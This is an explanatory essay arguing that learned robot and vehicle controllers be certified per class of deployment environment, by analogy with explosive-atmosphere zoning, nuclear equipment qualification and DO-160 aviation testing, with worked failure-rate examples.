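# Certifying learned controllers by class of deployment environment

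## Why a learned controller's reliability depends on where it works

A learned controller is software that chooses a machine's actions and is developed by training on data or by trial and error, rather than written rule by rule. Self-driving cars, drones and mobile robots increasingly depend on it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes the large models that these machines are starting to use as stochastic, meaning the same input can produce different outputs, and opaque, meaning nobody can tell from the program how it will behave in a new situation.

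Before a learned controller is used near people, somebody has to decide whether it is reliable enough, usually from its failure rate in tests. That rate can change a great deal from one place to another, even if the software stays the same. Certifiers already approve electrical equipment for a stated grade of explosive atmosphere, or for stated levels of heat, vibration or radiation, and anyone who installs it somewhere harsher breaches the certificate. A regulator might similarly certify each learned controller for a class of environment.

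### Training and the input distribution

Most learned controllers are built around a neural network, a formula with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers that are set by training. The network takes in sensor readings, such as camera images, speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle, and outputs an action, such as a steering angle. In imitation learning, engineers collect records of people doing the job and adjust the numbers until the network's outputs are close to what those people did. In reinforcement learning, the machine, usually a simulated one, tries actions and receives a score, and the training program makes high-scoring actions more likely. The scoring can be simple. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) gave a simulated car 1 point for reaching its destination and subtracted 0.75 for a collision and 0.75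 for leaving the road.

Training improves a controller's average performance over the situations in its training data. A situation that makes up a third of the data counts for roughly a third of that average, and one that appears only twice counts for almost nothing. In a situation that never appeared, the controller's formula still gives an output, but that output may or may not be sensible.

A controller's input distribution is how often it meets each kind of situation in a given place and period. Training fits the controller to the input distribution it was trained on, so how well it works elsewhere depends on how closely the inputs there resemble those in training. People sometimes misjudge this resemblance. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), even a change too small for people to notice may take a robot outside the range where its training data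 support reliable behaviour.

Hand-written software also fails in conditions its programmers did not foresee, but an engineer can usually read a rule in the code and see which conditions it depends on, such as a dry floor. A neural network has no such readable rules, so testers have to run it to find the conditions it depends on.

### The failure rate as an average

To measure a failure rate, testers freeze the controller, so its parameters stop changing, and run it on fresh trials. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, did this for a simulated aircraft-like vehicle. A landing counted as safe only if position, speed, pitch and ground contact were all within limits. They froze one controller after every million steps of training. Its success rate rose and fell, from 89.8% after two million steps to 79.4% after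 five million, 94.1% after seven, 87.2% after eight and 95.7% after ten. A measured rate therefore applies only to the frozen version tested, and a later version needs its own test.

It also belongs to an environment. Sort the situations that a controller might face into n kinds. Let w₁ be the share of trips that are of kind 1 in some environment, and f₁ the fraction of those trips on which the controller fails, and so on for the other kinds. The overall failure rate λ is then

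λ = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

The w's describe the place, and the f's describe how well this controller handles each kind of situation. Calculating a failure rate requires both, so a controller's reliability can only be stated for a particular place.

This way of counting is older than modern machine learning. In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) divide the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimate the error rate in each, and add up the rates, weighting each cell by how often inputs fall there. They take the weights from what software engineers call an operational profile, an idea they trace to work by Musa in 1993. Robotics researchers have arrived at much the same measure. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines a robot's performance as its mean over a distribution of real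 environments, including their lighting, backgrounds and objects. Wang and colleagues write the success rate of controller π in city C as S(π, C), where the "city" is a probability distribution over stretches of road and traffic scenarios. On approval, Jiang and Yang conclude that confidence in a controller is not "a universal property independent of the deployment environment".

### A delivery robot in two kinds of yard

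Consider a delivery robot, invented for illustration along with all its numbers. It carries parcels across yards, some covered and some open to the weather. Its owner may tolerate failure on at most 1 trip in 1,000, or 0.1%. The robot fails on 0.02% of trips in covered yards and on 0.8% of trips in open ones. Two sites each run 10,000 trips:

| Invented site | Covered trips | Expected failures there | Open trips | Expected failures there | Overall rate | Limit of 0.1% |
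|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% covered | 9,000 | 1.8 | 1,000 | 8 | 0.098% | met |
| Even mix | 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 40 | 0.41% | exceeded |

The robot is the same in both rows. Only the weights differ, and they take it from just inside the limit to four times over it. The robot passes narrowly at the mostly covered site and would fail there if open trips exceeded about 10.3% of the total.

At the site that passes, however, open yards account for a tenth of the trips and about four fifths of the failures. The failure rate in open yards is eight times the limit at both sites, and anyone who works in one is exposed to that rate. The average is still useful for a site as a whole, since a site that keeps to nine covered trips in ten will see fewer than one failure per thousand, but it doesn't measure the risk to the people in each yard.

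The tester's choice of trips matters as much. Zhao and colleagues point out that developers usually collect balanced training data, with every category well represented, so a test on similar data may not match the mix in use. A balanced test of the invented robot would give 0.41%, and the tester would reject it for a site where it meets the limit. If most of the test trips were under cover, the tester would approve it for a site where it exceeds the limit.

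### Two kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution of inputs in testing and the one in use. The delivery robot undergoes one when it moves to the evenly mixed site, where the same situations occur in different proportions. Statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines it as a change in the input distribution while the rule that links inputs to correct answers stays the same. Its example is a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons, where the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

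Researchers also use the term for a change in what the right action is. Drivers keep right in Boston and left in Singapore, so a similar view of an empty two-lane road calls for opposite lanes. Wang and colleagues took a controller that had learned to imitate Boston drivers and ran it on simulated Singapore streets, where it reached its destination 42% of the time. After further training in a simulator they built from Singapore's map, it succeeded more than 90% of the time. The cities' road layouts also differ, so the 42% reflects both kinds of shift. The distinction between the two kinds also depends on the controller's inputs, because if one input records which side to drive on, the controller no longer receives the same input in both cities.

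If only the proportions of situations change, and testers already know the failure rate for each kind of situation, they can certify the controller using a new overall rate, calculated by changing the weights in the sum, without running new trials. If the right action changes, those failure rates are out of date and testers have to measure them again.

*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) offers a way to tell how much of a fall in performance comes from each. It works with a shared set of inputs, ones that occur both in the old place and in the new. The calculation goes from the old place to the new in three steps:

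1. Keep the old error rates and change the mix of inputs from the old place's to the shared one.
2. Hold the shared mix fixed and swap the old error rates for the new ones.
3. Keep the new error rates and change the mix from the shared one to the new place's.

The change in step 2 comes from a different right answer, and the rest comes from different inputs. For the delivery robot, step 2 contributes nothing, so the whole rise of 0.312 percentage points comes from moving 40% of the trips out from under a roof.

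The method needs inputs that occur in both environments, and there may be none. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) shows that where the inputs do not overlap, the usual measure of how much the right answer changes is not well defined. Re-weighting also fails there. For example, a tester who has only run the robot under a roof has no f for rain on the camera, and re-weighting the existing data cannot provide it.

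### How far failure rates move

In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulation. They trained four controllers, each with a different reinforcement-learning method, to steer a small robot to a goal, then froze them and ran each for 10,000 episodes under every condition. An episode failed if the robot missed its objective or committed more safety violations than allowed. The noise in the table is random error scaled to a tenth of each signal's range, and "Lag" marks the two methods that penalise safety violations during training.

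| Controller | Failures, no noise | Failures, noise in the actions | Failures, noise in actions and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10.6% | 10.4% | 47.9% |
| PPO-Lag | 7.8% | 8.1% | 78.7% |
| TRPO | 12.3% | 11.8% | 37.9% |
| TRPO-Lag | 2.9% | 3.0% | 68.2% |

Adding noise to the actions alone made little difference, but adding it to the sensors as well made performance much worse. It also changed the ranking: TRPO was the worst of the four in clean conditions and the best in noisy ones. The controller that did best in clean conditions failed two times in three in noisy ones, so a buyer choosing for a site with poor sensors could not rely on the clean test.

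Larger robot models show the same sensitivity. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), the success rate of the SmolVLA model fell from 79% on unchanged simulated tasks to 34% with an altered camera view, 55% with a different background and 60% with different lighting. *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) tested six current models under similar changes. Success averaged 58% under camera changes and 60% under changes to the robot itself, and a model's rank on the unchanged tasks did not predict its robustness. The six models handled lighting changes well, whereas SmolVLA's success rate fell by 19 points. The conditions that matter therefore differ between controllers, which makes it harder to define one set of classes for all of them.

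All of these are simulations in which researchers deliberately disturbed the conditions. Evidence from public roads is thinner. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, counted crashes serious enough to report to the police over about 50 million driverless miles by Waymo's robotaxis. The overall rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, with 1.10 in Phoenix, 1.16 in Los Angeles, 1.56 in San Francisco and 3.60 in Austin. Austin's figure is based on only two crashes, and the difference between Phoenix (31 crashes) and San Francisco (25) could be due to chance.

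Human drivers in the same study crashed about twice as often per mile in Phoenix as in San Francisco, whereas Waymo's cars, if anything, crashed more often in San Francisco. Part of the human difference may come from reporting rules, since Arizona's damage threshold for a police report is $300 and California's is $1,000. Still, the contrast is a reason to doubt that a city is simply easy or hard regardless of who is driving. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo has yet to operate.

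### One certificate per environment class

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) surveys 104 papers on computer-controlled machines and sets out how a guarantee about a model can be extended to a real system. The guarantee holds in a real environment only if the assumptions behind it are true there. The paper's worked example of such an assumption is "no distribution shift", which an operator can hardly check directly. It is much easier to check a feature of the site, such as whether a yard has a roof.

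An environment class is a defined set of operating conditions for which a certifier issues one certificate. The class certificate states that a named version of a controller meets a stated failure limit, with stated confidence, in that class. The invented robot would get a certificate for covered yards, where its failure rate is a fifth of the limit, and none for open yards. This is stricter than judging by the average failure rate. The mostly covered site meets the limit overall, but it would have to give up its open-yard trips or make them another way. Regulators already impose similar restrictions. For example, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways in November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

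Whether the proposal can work depends on three practical questions. One is how to define the classes. "Open yard" covers both a dry noon and a wet night, and a class that broad brings back the averaging problem on a smaller scale. Narrow classes avoid this but require more certificates and more testing.

Another question is how to police use outside the class. A robot certified for covered yards can leave through an open gate, and conditions can change around a machine that has not moved. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported that Waymo suspended its service in the San Francisco Bay Area because of heavy rain and flooding. Waymo made that decision itself, and a certification scheme would need some assurance that operators will stop using their machines when conditions fall outside the certified class.

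The failure rate across a class also depends on how often yards are misclassified. Suppose that one in ten of the yards recorded as covered is really open, and that all the yards have equal traffic. The robot would fail on 0.098% of trips across those yards, the same rate as at the mostly covered site. The operator's pooled records would show the fleet within its limit, even though the failure rate in one yard in ten was eight times that limit.

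## How equipment is certified for explosive and harsh environments

For decades, engineers have matched electrical equipment to its surroundings under two kinds of regime. One covers places where flammable gas, vapour or dust may be in the air and the equipment could ignite it. The other, environmental qualification, deals with surroundings that may stop the equipment from working. It requires engineers to show by test or analysis that the equipment works under stated conditions, such as heat, steam, vibration or radiation.

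### Grading places by how often gas is present

An explosion needs a flammable mixture of gas and air and a source of ignition, in the same place at the same moment. Suppose a switch sparks at random s times a year, and gas surrounds it for a fraction g of the time. The expected number of ignitions a year is then

g × s

To take invented numbers, a switch that sparks once in ten years would ignite gas about once in 10,000 years where gas is present 0.1% of the time, and once in 100 years where gas is present 10% of the time. To make the second place as safe as the first, an engineer has to fit a switch that sparks a hundred times less often. The regime for hazardous locations follows this logic. The site operator grades each place by how often gas is present, and the grade determines how well protected the equipment there must be. (The multiplication assumes that leaks and sparks are unrelated,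 which is wrong if, say, a falling load breaks a pipe and a cable together.)

In Britain this grading is a legal duty under *The Dangerous Substances and Explosive Atmospheres Regulations 2002*, usually shortened to DSEAR. The country's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publishes guidance on how to do it. HSE's *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources* starts with a list of the sources of release, meaning the points where gas or vapour can get out. The classifier then grades each source by how often it releases anything. Engineers use three grades:

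- A continuous source releases gas all or most of the time, like the liquid surface inside a vented tank.
- A primary source releases it from time to time in normal operation.
- A secondary source releases it only after a foreseeable fault or mistake.

HSE's *Hazardous area classification and Laboratory operations* classifies pouring a volatile solvent from one container to another as a primary source of release, and knocking the container onto the floor as a secondary one.

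The same substance can be harmless in one process and dangerous in another. Pouring a solvent below its flash point, the lowest temperature at which it gives off enough vapour to ignite, creates no hazardous area. But if a chemist distils that solvent and the condenser's cooling fails, hot vapour escapes and the risk is much greater. Whoever classifies the area therefore needs to know the process temperature and pressure as well as which liquid it uses.

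The next factor is ventilation, which can shrink a hazardous area or make it negligible by diluting a leak below the concentration at which it can burn. In a pit with no airflow, vapour from even a rare leak may linger long enough to justify a more severe grade. The classification therefore depends on things that hold no gas, and HSE tells assessors to ask what happens if the fans lose power and whether a new wall or building blocks the natural draught around nearby plant.

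The classifier combines the grade of release and the ventilation to assign one of three zones. The hours in the table are in common use, but nobody has officially adopted them.

| Zone | Explosive gas atmosphere | Unofficial limit, hours a year | Share of the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Present continuously, for long periods or frequently | More than 1,000 | More than 11% |
| 1 | Likely to occur occasionally in normal operation | 10 to 1,000 | 0.1% to 11% |
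| 2 | Unlikely in normal operation, and brief if it does occur | Less than 10 | Less than 0.1% |

Anywhere outside the three gas zones is classed as non-hazardous. Zones 20, 21 and 22 are the equivalents for dust. By the unofficial figures, Zone 1 covers a hundredfold range of exposure, so a place with gas present for 15 hours a year is in the same zone as one with gas present for 900. The person classifying a place doesn't need a precise figure unless it is near a boundary, and HSE considers a purely qualitative judgement adequate in most situations.

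The classifier also needs to decide how far each zone extends, since equipment a few metres from a leak may be in clean air. The classifier can take this distance from a code of practice that describes a typical installation of the same type. HSE's guidance on storing flammable liquids, for instance, suggests treating every drum store as Zone 2 up to one metre above the stack. The classifier can also calculate the distance. For a leak under pressure, the Institute of Petroleum's code estimates how fast gas escapes through a small hole, and shows how the jet's momentum and the gas's buoyancy affect how far it travels before it is too dilute to burn. For a liquid spill from a 2.5-litre bottle, HSE estimates that the flammable layer may reach a metre in radius but only a very small height above the liquid. The classifier records the results on data sheets and on drawings, which show the zones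 above, below and around each plant item.

### What the zones leave out

Zones grade how likely an explosive atmosphere is and how long it lasts, not how much harm an explosion would do. A valve in an empty field and the same valve beside a crowded workshop can therefore both be in Zone 2. Where the consequences matter, HSE recommends using better-protected equipment or restricting what people do in the zone, and generally advises against classifying the area more cautiously than the likely presence of gas justifies.

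HSE describes the problems caused by a proposal to class an aircraft hangar as Zone 1, even though people working there would only rarely handle fuel above its flash point. The floor needed regular sweeping, but a floor-cleaning machine certified for Zone 1 was hard to find. HSE advises against writing an exception to allow an unprotected machine. It recommends a more realistic classification, with special instructions for the rare occasions when someone uses a more volatile fuel.

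Area classification also excludes catastrophic failures, such as a vessel or pipeline bursting, which engineers assess in a separate hazard study. Equipment suitable for Zone 2 is therefore protected against the small leaks that the classifier considered, but its certificate gives no assurance of safety if a tank ruptures. In some places, classification doesn't work as a safeguard. Fuel that leaks beside a furnace will reach a flame whatever switches and motors are installed, so safety there depends on sound pipes and on detecting and isolating leaks quickly.

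Some hazardous zones, which HSE calls transient, exist only during certain operations. For example, a hazardous area may exist around a road tanker while workers fill or empty it, but not once they have finished. Marking the bay as permanently hazardous on a drawing would be too strict for most of the day, but omitting the zone would be wrong during every transfer, so the site relies on working procedures to keep ignition sources away during transfers. An operator may also suspend an existing zone, for example to let a crane in for maintenance, by isolating the plant under written instructions or a formal permit.

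Vehicles fit this regime poorly because they move between zones and contain many possible ignition sources, including hot exhausts, overheating brakes and static electricity. Certified vehicles are expensive. HSE guidance from the early 2000s mentions vehicles with a gas detector that shuts off the engine and isolates other ignition sources. Their sellers did not claim that these vehicles met the rules for certified equipment, and suggested them only where the risk was remote.

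### Matching equipment to the zone

Once the zones are on the drawing, the operator chooses equipment. European and British law sorts it into three categories. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes worldwide electrical standards, has an equivalent scale of equipment protection levels, Ga, Gb and Gc, where G stands for gas.

| Category | Protection level | Must not ignite gas | Allowed in |
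|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ga | Even after rare faults | Zones 0, 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Gb | In normal use or after faults that designers normally expect | Zones 1 and 2 |
| 3 | Gc | In normal use | Zone 2 |

Manufacturers reach these levels in different ways. An intrinsically safe circuit carries too little energy to make a spark that could ignite gas. Its most protective form, coded "ia", is suitable even for Zone 0. Gas may get into a flameproof enclosure, coded "d", and explode there, but the walls contain the blast, and the narrow gaps at the joints cool the escaping gases before they reach the air outside. In normal use, equipment of type "n", for Zone 2, avoids producing sparks or hot surfaces that could ignite gas.

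Some gases require narrower gaps than others, because a hydrogen flame can get through a gap that would stop a propane flame. Laboratories measure the widest gap that still stops the flame and the smallest electrical current whose spark ignites the gas. They use the results to sort gases into groups. Propane is typical of group IIA, ethylene of IIB, and hydrogen and acetylene of IIC, whose gases ignite most easily. Equipment for IIC is also suitable for IIB and IIA. Group I is for mines, where the usual danger is methane.

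Gas can also ignite with no spark, simply by touching a hot surface. Each item therefore has a temperature class, which gives the hottest its surface may become:

| Temperature class | T1 | T2 | T3 | T4 | T5 | T6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum surface temperature | 450 °C | 300 °C | 200 °C | 135 °C | 100 °C | 85 °C |

The operator has to choose a class whose maximum surface temperature is below the gas's ignition temperature. A gas that ignites at 250 °C rules out T1 and T2 and permits T3 to T6. If several flammable materials may be present, the whole area takes the strictest classification that any of them needs.

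To see how the steps lead to a marking, suppose the invented delivery robot has to collect sample bottles from a chemical works bay where workers fill drums with diethyl ether. DSEAR's definition of equipment includes mobile devices, so the robot needs the right protection for every area it enters.

1. The classifier lists the sources. Vapour leaves the neck of each drum during filling, which makes it a primary source. A split hose would be a secondary one.
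2. Ether's flash point is far below freezing, so it gives off flammable vapour in any weather. The bay is open on one side and has a reasonable airflow.
3. The classifier draws Zone 1 to a distance of 1.5 metres around the filling point. Zone 2 extends three metres further, close to the floor, because ether vapour is heavier than air.
4. The robot has to reach the drum, so it needs Category 1 or 2.
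5. Ether belongs to gas group IIB and ignites at roughly 175 °C. A T3 surface could reach 200 °C, which is too hot, so the robot needs T4 or better.

The label on the robot's motor might read "II 2 G Ex db IIB T4 Gb". The first part means surface industry rather than mining (II), Category 2, for gas (G). The rest means explosion-protected (Ex), with a flameproof enclosure (db), for gas group IIB, temperature class T4 and protection level Gb. If the works switched to carbon disulphide, which ignites at about 90 °C and belongs to group IIC, the motor would no longer be suitable, even in the same location. If the robot only had to pass four metres from the bay, Category 3 would be enough. The marking covers only the risk of ignition, not whether the robot will drive into a drum.

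The traditional North American system uses classes and divisions. Class I is for flammable gases and vapours, Class II for combustible dust and Class III for easily ignited fibres, such as cotton lint. Division 1 covers places where the hazard can exist in normal operation, so it combines Zones 0 and 1, and Division 2 roughly matches Zone 2. Gases fall into four groups: A (acetylene), B (hydrogen), C (ethylene) and D (propane and methane). The US National Electrical Code now also contains a zone system, added to align with the IEC's. But a motor certified for Zone 1 is not automatically acceptable in Division 1, because part of a Division 1 area may contain gas nearly all the time.

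### Who certifies, who classifies and who checks

The manufacturer is responsible for the equipment's certificate. In Britain and the EU, an independent body has to examine the design of Category 1 equipment and electrical Category 2 equipment, but the manufacturer can assess Category 3 equipment alone. Whoever does the assessment only has to show that the equipment meets the requirements for its category, gas group and temperature class, and doesn't need to know which site will buy it.

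The employer is responsible for classifying the site. *Equipment & protective systems for use in potentially explosive atmospheres* (2017), a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, describes the usual team as a process or chemical engineer, a control and electrical engineer, and the person who manages the plant's operation. At least one of them should have experience of area classification. The team assigns the zones but doesn't have to test any equipment. The employer then buys products marked for those zones.

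DSEAR also requires the employer to have a person competent in explosion protection verify the site's overall explosion safety before anyone uses the workplace for the first time. Competence can come from experience, professional training or both, and the regulation doesn't require the verifier to be independent of the employer. Where necessary, the employer must also put up warning signs at the entrances to hazardous places. If two or more employers share the workplace, the one responsible for it must coordinate the precautions.

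After the workplace opens, the employer must keep the risk assessment up to date and review it whenever there is reason to suspect that it is no longer valid, or when the workplace or the work changes significantly. The table of categories and zones applies by default, but the regulations allow a different selection of equipment where the risk assessment supports it.

This division of labour lets one certificate serve thousands of sites, as long as the manufacturer and the operator mean the same thing by "Zone 1". However, a valid certificate can be useless if the employer has classified the area wrongly. Inspectors can enforce the duties, but the scheme depends first on the employer's own classification.

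### Qualifying equipment for a nuclear plant

Electrical equipment in a nuclear power plant may have to work during an accident that fills the building with steam and radiation. Plants usually have several copies of an important device in case one fails, but the same steam could disable all of them. According to the IEEE standard (IEEE, 2003), one purpose of qualifying such equipment is to reduce this risk of common-cause failure.

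The main US rule is 10 CFR 50.49 (section 50.49 of title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations), which dates from 1983. Its title in the government's online edition, the eCFR, is *Environmental qualification of electric equipment important to safety for nuclear power plants*. The rule covers the electrical equipment that plants rely on to shut the reactor down, keep its coolant contained or limit a release of radioactivity. It also covers other electrical equipment whose failure could prevent those functions, and certain instruments for monitoring the plant after an accident.

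The rule defines a mild environment as one that never becomes significantly more severe than it is during normal operation, including the occasional disturbances that a plant expects. It does not cover equipment in mild environments. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls the environments that the rule does cover "harsh" in its guidance. A room that is hot every day is mild if an accident would make it no worse, while a cool, dry room is harsh if a broken pipe could fill it with steam. The boundary depends on the worst accident that designers must plan for, whereas a zone in explosion protection depends on how often gas is present and for how long.

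Other NRC regulations still require equipment in mild environments to suit its surroundings, and the usual way to meet them is to write the expected conditions into the design and purchase specifications. For mechanical equipment in harsh environments, the operator generally shows that the non-metallic parts can withstand the accident conditions, according to NRC review guidance.

For electrical equipment in a harsh environment, the plant has to establish the conditions at the exact location. These include:

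- temperature and pressure over time in the most severe accident during or after which the equipment must work
- humidity, and flooding if water could cover the equipment
- the chemicals in any emergency spray, assuming the worst mixture that a single failure in the spray system could produce
- the radiation dose from the whole installed life plus the dose from the accident
- combined effects, where two stresses together may do more damage than each alone

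Equipment that would survive all this when new might fail when old, because heat and radiation make seals and cable insulation brittle. The rule therefore requires a tester to age the sample first, naturally or artificially, to the state it will be in at the end of its installed life. If that isn't practicable, the tester may age it to a shorter designated life. The plant must then replace or refurbish the equipment at the end of that period, unless further qualification work shows that it can last longer. The equipment's qualified life is the period for which the evidence shows that it will still work in an accident.

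Testers usually speed up ageing in an oven, on the principle that heat accelerates the chemical reactions behind it. The standard calculation is the Arrhenius equation:

service life = oven time × exp[(E/k)(1/T₁ − 1/T₂)]

T₁ is the service temperature and T₂ is the oven temperature, both in kelvins. E is the material's activation energy, which measures how strongly heat speeds up the reaction, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin.

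The rule also requires added margins to cover unquantified uncertainties, such as variation between production batches or inaccuracy in the test instruments. It gives no figures, but the IEEE standard suggests values, including 8 °C on the peak accident temperature and 10% on the accident radiation dose. Any caution that engineers have already built into their estimates of local conditions does not count towards the margin unless they can quantify it and show that it is large enough.

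Suppose a hypothetical pressure sensor is inside the reactor building, where the temperature is normally 50 °C and would rise to 150 °C in the worst accident. The sensor would absorb 100 kilograys of radiation (the gray is the standard unit of absorbed dose) in 40 years of normal service and 500 more in the accident. Its most vulnerable part is a seal with an activation energy of 0.8 electronvolts.

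1. The tester keeps the sensor in an oven at 120 °C for 2,100 hours, about twelve and a half weeks. By the equation, this is equivalent to 40 years at 50 °C.
2. The tester gives it 650 kilograys: 100 for normal service, 500 for the accident and a margin of 50.
3. The tester puts the sensor in a steam chamber, which follows the accident's temperature and pressure curve with a peak of 158 °C instead of 150 °C, and sprays it with the emergency chemicals. The sensor has to give accurate readings for as long as the plant would need them.
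4. The plant records the conditions, the performance required and the results in a qualification file, with a qualified life of 40 years.

The end product is this file, which serves the same purpose for the sensor as the Ex marking does for a motor. The plant has to keep the file in auditable form for as long as the sensor is installed or in storage.

The 40-year figure depends on the location as much as on the sensor. If the same sensor were installed at 60 °C, the same oven test would support only about 17 years. An activation energy of 0.7 instead of 0.8 would have a similar effect, reducing the 40 years at 50 °C to 21. A qualified life is therefore only as reliable as the local temperature records and material data used to calculate it.

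A plant does not have to run a full test on every item. The rule accepts four kinds of evidence:

- a test of an identical item, with supporting analysis if the test conditions were only similar
- a test of a similar item, with supporting analysis
- operating experience with identical or similar equipment under similar conditions, again with analysis
- analysis combined with partial test data that support its assumptions and conclusions

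All four need some data from real equipment, so a calculation alone is never enough. The NRC's regulatory guide *Environmental Qualification of Certain Electric Equipment Important to Safety* (1984) describes in more detail one method that the commission's staff accept.

The definition of the worst accident may change. On July 1, 2026, the NRC announced a proposal to overhaul reactor licensing, which its chairman, Ho Nieh, said would remove "unnecessary conservatism" (NRC, 2026). The proposal would define design basis events, the events that a plant's design must withstand, separately from more extreme ones, and would revise the definition in 10 CFR 50.49 to match. If an accident no longer counted as a design basis event, equipment would no longer have to survive it, and a room classified as harsh only because of that accident would become mild, even though neither the room nor the equipment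 had changed.

### A separate category for each stress on an aircraft

A nuclear plant can work out the conditions at each sensor's location, but the manufacturer of an aircraft radio often can't, because customers may install the radio in different places on many types of aircraft. Aviation therefore uses standard test levels, set out in DO-160, *Environmental Conditions and Test Procedures for Airborne Equipment*, from RTCA, a US non-profit that develops aviation standards. Revision G appeared in 2010. Aviation authorities accept DO-160 tests as evidence that equipment can withstand conditions on board.

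DO-160 has 23 chapters of tests, each for a different stress or group of stresses, such as temperature and altitude, humidity, vibration, water, sand and dust, fungus, salt fog, radio interference, lightning and ice. One chapter tests whether the equipment could ignite an explosive atmosphere. In each chapter the manufacturer chooses a category, usually according to where on the aircraft the equipment will go. For humidity, category A, for the controlled conditions of a cabin, requires 48 hours of damp heat. Category C, for equipment exposed to outside air, requires 144 hours, and category B, for severe humidity, requires 240 hours at a higher temperature. An X in any chapter means the manufacturer did not do the test.

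Suppose that a manufacturer wants to sell an invented navigation unit for equipment bays with no pressurisation or heating, where condensation may drip from above. Part of its qualification record might read:

| Stress | Category | What the unit passed |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature and altitude | D2 | Conditions without pressurisation or temperature control, up to 50,000 feet |
| Temperature variation | B | Changes of 5 °C a minute |
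| Humidity | B | 240 hours of severe damp heat |
| Waterproofness | W | Dripping water |
| Salt fog | X | Not tested |

The manufacturer lists the categories on an environmental qualification form and can print them as a string of letters on the unit's nameplate. The installer compares them with the conditions in a particular bay. As far as these stresses go, this unit would be acceptable in a dry, heated cabin. In a seaplane compartment open to sea spray, the X for salt fog would stop the installation until somebody tested the unit. It might well pass, but the installer has no evidence either way.

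As with explosion protection, the manufacturer tests the equipment without seeing where it will be installed, and someone else has to match it to the location. But here the installer has many more entries to check.

### Ordered grades and separate stresses

Most grades in explosion protection are ordered, so equipment that meets a stricter grade also meets the less strict ones. Category 1 equipment may be used in Zones 0, 1 and 2, group IIC equipment is suitable for IIB and IIA, and T6 equipment is cool enough wherever T3 is required. The order has a physical basis, because equipment that won't ignite gas where it is always present won't ignite it where it is rare, and a surface below 85 °C (the T6 limit) is also below 200 °C (the T3 limit).

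Three categories, three gas groups and six temperature classes give 54 possible combinations for gas outside mines. A product certified at the highest grade on all three scales covers every combination, though it usually costs more. Products below that level may not be comparable. A Category 1 motor of class T3 is better protected against faults than a Category 2 motor of class T4, but only the second is cool enough to use around ether. The operator has to check each scale separately, because a high grade on one cannot make up for a low grade on another. Even Category 1 equipment certified for gas must also be certified for dust before it is used in a dusty atmosphere.

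Environmental qualification also ranks tests by severity, but it uses many more scales, each with fewer levels. A unit that passes 240 hours of severe damp heat has covered the 48-hour test, but that result is no evidence that it can withstand vibration or lightning. Similarly, one location in a nuclear plant may be hot with little radiation, and another cooler with a great deal. Neither is harsher in every respect, so qualifying equipment for one does not qualify it for the other.

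Giving every combination of stresses its own class would be impractical. Even if each of DO-160's 23 chapters had only two categories, there would be more than eight million combinations. Marking each stress separately avoids this. The manufacturer runs one set of tests for each stress, and an installer can compare each result with the conditions in any bay, including one that nobody had in mind during testing. This works as long as the stresses act more or less independently. Where they don't, passing each test separately may not show that the equipment can survive all the stresses at once, which is why the nuclear rule also requires plants to consider combined effects.

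## Whether environment classes suit a learned controller

Explosion protection and environmental qualification rely on five facts about ordinary equipment:

- A few measurable quantities describe its surroundings.
- Engineers understand physically how it fails.
- Many grades come in order of severity, so equipment that passes a strict one can also go wherever a milder one applies.
- Running the equipment doesn't change the class of its surroundings.
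- The item on site is the same as the item in the test laboratory.

A learned controller departs from all five to some degree. The order of severity matters most when designing a scheme, because without it a certifier can't use one strict test in place of several milder ones.

### Describing an environment with a few measurements

An engineer choosing a motor for a hazardous area needs to know how often gas is present, which gas it is and how easily it ignites. The equivalent for a delivery robot might be the light level, the floor surface and the number of people nearby. If a few conditions like these predicted the robot's failure rate, a certifier could use them to define environment classes.

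Tests on real robots give this some support. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes each task by a set of factors and fits a statistical model of how performance depends on them. The model predicted performance well, and using it to pick the most informative trial to run next reduced the number of trials needed.

It is harder to know whether a list is complete. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found that simulated robot arms succeeded far less often after small changes, especially to the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position. But *RoboArena* (2025) compared controllers on real robots and lists their ability to cope with varied viewpoints, lighting and backgrounds as one of their main strengths. Those robots were more reliable at pushing or picking up objects than at using tools or handling cloth, so classes based on lighting would have missed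 much of what made their tasks hard. Engineers also seldom write down what a controller depends on. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions from the 104 papers they studied and found that the papers often left sensing and perception underspecified and rarely stated an assumption about the neural network.

A class only has to specify the conditions that change the failure rate enough to matter. A certifier can look for a missing condition by running one controller at several sites in the same class. If the failure rates differ by more than chance, the definition omits a condition that matters. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) contains a likely example. A driving controller trained only in Boston had a collision rate of 0.01% there, and of 0.10%, 0.45% and 0.51% in three districts of Singapore. The districts share a traffic code,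 so "Singapore" looks too broad to be a class, although at rates this low a handful of collisions could explain part of the difference between districts.

Certifiers can therefore start from a short list of conditions, as long as they expect to revise it.

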